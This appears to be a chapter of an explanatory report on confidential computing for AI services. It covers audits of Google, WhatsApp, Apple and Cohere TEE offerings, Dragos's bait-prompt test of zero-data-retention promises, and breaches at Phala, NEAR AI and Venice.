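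Software inside a VM can also break out of it. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* describes a Kata flaw, fixed in version 3.31.0, that let a program with root inside a VM become root on the host. An attacker in one pod could have taken over the node, although the processor should still have kept the memory of any confidential VM there encrypted.

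## Audits and incidents in deployed services

The booking agent's customer probably won't read a launch policy or recompute a measurement. Like most people who use a confidential service, the customer will rely on a review by someone else, usually a volunteer or a consultancy that the provider pays.

### Google Confidential Space in 2022

Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine Confidential Space before its release. In *Confidential Space Security Review*, Gazdag, Brooks and Chlopecki (2022) reported no vulnerabilities in the parts they examined over 68 person-days. They read the source code of the program that requests attestation but tested Google's verification service only from the outside. They also note that reviewers often lack the time to read all the available code by hand.

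The review excluded side channels, physical access to the processor, and any attack in which the workload's author takes part. The last exclusion matters most to the booking agent's customer, because the booking company wrote the workload. If the company wrote a guardrail that approves everything, that flaw would be outside the review's scope.

The result is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns a private preview that ran on AMD SEV, which, unlike its successor SEV-SNP, didn't stop the hypervisor from altering memory. The reviewers' advice is more relevant today. They recommended publishing a timetable for security patches and giving customers better guidance on launch policies and data-release rules. In 2025, Pey, Gazdag and Costa were still warning about data-release rules that omit a check of the operating system image.

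### Eight serious findings at WhatsApp

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI features, such as message summaries, to encrypted conversations. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes servers that use AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and decrypt messages inside a TEE that Meta's administrators should be unable to read. The TEE has to protect users from Meta, which both writes the code and runs the service.

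An audit before launch found several vulnerabilities that broke this protection, and Meta has patched all of them, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). An automated summary of the audit, thenote.app's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, puts the number of high-severity findings at eight. It gives two main causes:

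- The system loaded untrusted data after the processor had taken the measurement. Examples are environment variables and the ACPI tables, which describe the virtual hardware to the operating system.
- The system checked the security patch level of machines incorrectly.

The first cause is that some settings are not measured. Linux has an environment variable that makes a program load an extra library before its own code starts. An operator free to set this variable could load a library that copies every message without changing the measurement. Malicious ACPI tables can have a similar effect, as a flaw in Contrast showed. The second cause is a fault in the verifier, which could misread a machine's version and therefore accept a machine with a known vulnerability.

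For a user, the eight findings are arguably more reassuring than the absence of findings in NCC Group's audit, because these auditors showed they could find flaws of this kind and Meta fixed what they found. The findings also show how much Meta's engineers had missed in a system they had designed to keep Meta out. The auditors themselves missed that an attacker could relay Private Processing's reports, which Sardar and colleagues later discovered.

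### Whether a TEE belongs in a private conversation

Some critics would object to processing private messages in TEEs even if every flaw had a patch. End-to-end encryption is meant to keep a conversation readable only to its participants, and not to the company that carries the messages. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) raise this objection in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone than about those that need more computing power, because the company's server then has to process the message. Companies present TEEs as the solution, but Portnoy and Klosowski dispute that TEEs settle the conflict.

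*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an American Civil Liberties Union article, argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It says anyone who really wants AI in their chats should run it on their own device. The EFF demands that users have an accessible way to turn off AI access, and that AI built into a device read encrypted conversations only if the user opts in.

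Meta's answer rests mainly on the audit and on a design that is supposed to make its own administrators as powerless as any outsider. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a favourable assessment, adds that people already ask AI systems about worrying symptoms and that, without such protection, a court case can force a company to keep and disclose what they wrote. Someone who fears this may not ask at all. The assessment concludes that a company's promise isn't enough and that privacy needs a credible minimum of technical protection.

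Supporters and critics compare the TEE with different things. It is a clear improvement on an ordinary chatbot, whose operator can read everything. But compared with a conversation that never leaves the participants' phones, it also depends on a processor maker, a large body of server software and a data centre. The critics seem right about the second comparison, because chip makers exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim, and a company that runs its own servers is well placed to carry one out. The issue is more serious when one person's choice affects others, as with Side Chat, a feature Meta has announced that lets a user get private help from the AI on an existing conversation. The other people in that conversation chose only WhatsApp's encryption.

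### Apple's open inspection

An audit covers one version of a product, within limits that the provider usually agrees to in advance. Apple tries to avoid this problem with Private Cloud Compute by letting anyone examine any release. It has published a log of production builds, the source code of some security-critical parts, and a virtual research environment that lets researchers start the server software on a Mac. In 2024, it offered up to $1 million for the most serious kind of attack.

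Researchers don't need Apple's invitation or money to inspect the software, and they can examine each new version as easily as the first. But few results have been published, so it is hard to tell whether outsiders have searched thoroughly and found little or have mostly not searched. Much of the software comes without source code, which makes it slow to analyze, and researchers who find nothing rarely write about it.

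People can inspect the software in Private Cloud Compute's log, but they depend on the hardware's signature to know that a server runs it. Apple launched the service on servers with its own chips, so users rely mainly on Apple. With an AMD machine in Google's cloud, misleading users would require AMD and Google to collude, or one to deceive the other.

### Who does the verifying for Cohere's Model Vault

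Cohere sells language models to businesses. Its Model Vault Encrypted product runs them in confidential VMs with confidential GPUs, and Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers can check them. The booking company could use such a service to give its customers evidence about its remote model.

The customer installs the Cohere OHTTP proxy on its own machines. The proxy encrypts each request with a public key whose matching private key stays inside the confidential VM. Someone must first check the VM's attestation evidence, and who checks it depends on the processor.

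| Task | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Send a fresh challenge | The proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| Check the processor's report | The proxy, against AMD's certificates | Intel Trust Authority |
| Check the GPU | NVIDIA's service, whose signature the proxy checks | Intel Trust Authority |
| Compare measurements with the approved policy | The proxy | Intel Trust Authority, whose token the proxy checks |
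| Write the software in the VM | Cohere | Cohere |
| Supply the proxy | Cohere | Cohere |

With AMD hardware, the check runs on the customer's own computer, which is about as good as an ordinary business can expect. Cohere still has a large part in the check, as the last two rows show. A customer who installs the proxy without examining it lets Cohere choose the software that does the checking, much as Contrast's customers do with its command-line tool.

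Cohere's defence is that the software in the VM is open source and reproducible, and that the proxy installs a policy only if a public log contains its signature. This is a good arrangement as long as someone rebuilds the software.

Two of Cohere's other assurances are too strong. It writes that frequent checks reflect the environment's current state, but even a fresh report contains the launch measurement taken when the VM started. Cohere also recommends an Intel service that uses SGX reports to prove that Intel's verifier ran unmodified. It describes this as protection even against a rogue operator, but the TEE.fail researchers learned to forge SGX reports.

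Cohere's web app also shows customers a convenient verification badge, but anyone who looks only at the badge is relying on Cohere's word. The certificate that comes with every answer is more useful because the customer's own program can check it.

### Two million prompts with false passwords

Most AI services offer no attestation, so customers have to rely on the provider's promises. A common one is zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version in which the company doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request.

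OpenRouter, the forwarding service, lets customers restrict their requests to endpoints with a zero-data-retention policy. (An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model.) OpenRouter took the retention policies it listed from each provider's own terms, so customers who chose this setting were relying on the providers' own statements.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) tested such promises for the security company Dragos. Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*. Each prompt contained bait that existed nowhere else, such as web addresses, passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. If anyone visited an address or tried a key, the team knew which prompt it came from.

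At least three providers had intruders and did not know until Dragos told them, although the earliest intrusion dated from mid-July. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account, reports that at one provider the intruder took every request the team sent during several short periods, and that somebody tried some of the keys within hours. It also reports that the requests stolen at the other two included some with the zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag.

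Other leaks involved no break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request, sellers could turn on logging and read customers' prompts. The sellers the team traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the team's test servers. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) or no-collection flag. In response to OpenRouter's findings, MiniMax said its security monitoring had saved addresses from forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. It has turned this off for the routes it identified and deleted the saved addresses.

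OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. The tests had shown no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter now requires validation before restoring ZDR status and is adapting the bait method for regular use.

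The bait reveals only a minimum number of leaks, because an intruder who read the prompts but never tried a key would have left no trace. A provider that passed the test may therefore still have leaked. OpenRouter's 125 endpoints include some that nobody had caught breaking a promise, so the figure is not a count of broken promises.

The three breached providers show the limits of a privacy promise better than the dishonest sellers do, because they may have intended to keep theirs. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) includes the quote "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". A contract may not help either. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had retained data despite a contractual commitment not to. Agents have a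 further problem, because OpenRouter applies zero data retention (ZDR) only to the choice of model provider and not to tools such as web search. The booking agent could use a ZDR endpoint and still send the customer's travel dates to a search service that keeps them.

### Would attestation have caught the failures?

The answer depends on where the plaintext was. The answers below assume a service in which the customer's software checks an attestation report and then encrypts each prompt to a key held inside the TEE.

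| Failure | What attestation would have done |
|---|---|
| Intruder on the provider's ordinary servers | The intruder would have seen only encrypted prompts |
| Marketplace seller who logs requests | The customer's software would have refused a seller without a valid report |
| Address collector outside the TEE | The collector would have had nothing to read |
| Address collector inside the TEE | The report would have been valid, and only someone who read the code would have noticed |
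| Intruder who exploits a flaw inside the TEE | The report would have been valid while the intruder read prompts |

Attestation would have helped with much of what Dragos found, because requests often pass through several companies that can each see the whole prompt. But two companies that offered attested services had incidents in the same month.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a theft at Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. Miller believes Phala was one of the three providers OpenRouter removed. The attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, and the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode with its protection turned off. Miller thinks a properly used TEE would have stopped the theft, and adds that an outside developer had previously reported similar problems at Phala.

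The other was NEAR AI, whose servers ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, inside the TEE. SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can execute incoming data as code, so administrators are supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. A second bug, in the company's own proxy, let an outsider reach SGLang's control functions. An attestation report from the affected server would still have passed verification. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have watched users' requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode.

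The intruder also took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. These agents ran on an older system outside the TEE, so they had no attestation. An owner who had read about the company's confidential computing could easily have assumed that it covered their agent.

### How well volunteers read the code

NEAR AI publishes its configuration, so anyone could see that the password was missing. Miller recounts that teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's images since July. The reviewers noted in August that the control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. They missed the two steps that the attacker then used. The audit was closer to ideal than most, since it was public, independent and repeated for each version, but it didn't prevent the attack.

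Venice, a service that resells attested models, had a different flaw. The user's software sends a key for the TEE to encrypt the answer with, but the key is in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the code since March, one of them by Miller, had missed this flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of the shared component dstack, and none of the companies seems to offer rewards for finding flaws in it.

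Kang's research group audited six TEE-based AI systems and found more general problems, which it sorted into nine recurring kinds. In some cases, verification passed even though the service used a different model from the one the user had approved, or nobody had checked the settings that control how the model generates text. In others, there was no evidence that the CPU and the GPU had worked on the same request.

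Kang also notes that approved software can return the right answer and still write the prompt to a log that the operator can read. The group proposes proving mathematically that the software can't do this. One of its two prototypes, Bastion, proves that a compiled program for running a language model can't create, change or delete files and can send output only through one private channel. Whatever reads that channel could still keep the text, so the proof covers only part of the service. The program is also tiny compared with SGLang, and the other prototype runs a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Still, for a service that must retain nothing, such a proof is much closer to evidence than a policy or an audit, because it covers every run that its mathematical model of the program allows.

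### How many users check

Nobody seems to publish how many users verify attestation reports, but Miller's figures allow a rough guess about Phala's users. Services based on TEEs carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles daily. Until mid-November, Phala received most of its traffic from OpenRouter, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day. A customer who sends an ordinary request through OpenRouter connects to OpenRouter, not to Phala's TEE, so most people whose prompts Phala processed had probably never checked its attestation reports.

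The number of users who check by hand matters less when the check is automatic, as with Private Cloud Compute and Cohere's proxy. The booking company could also build the check into its customers' app, but a customer who suspects the company would then need an app from someone else.
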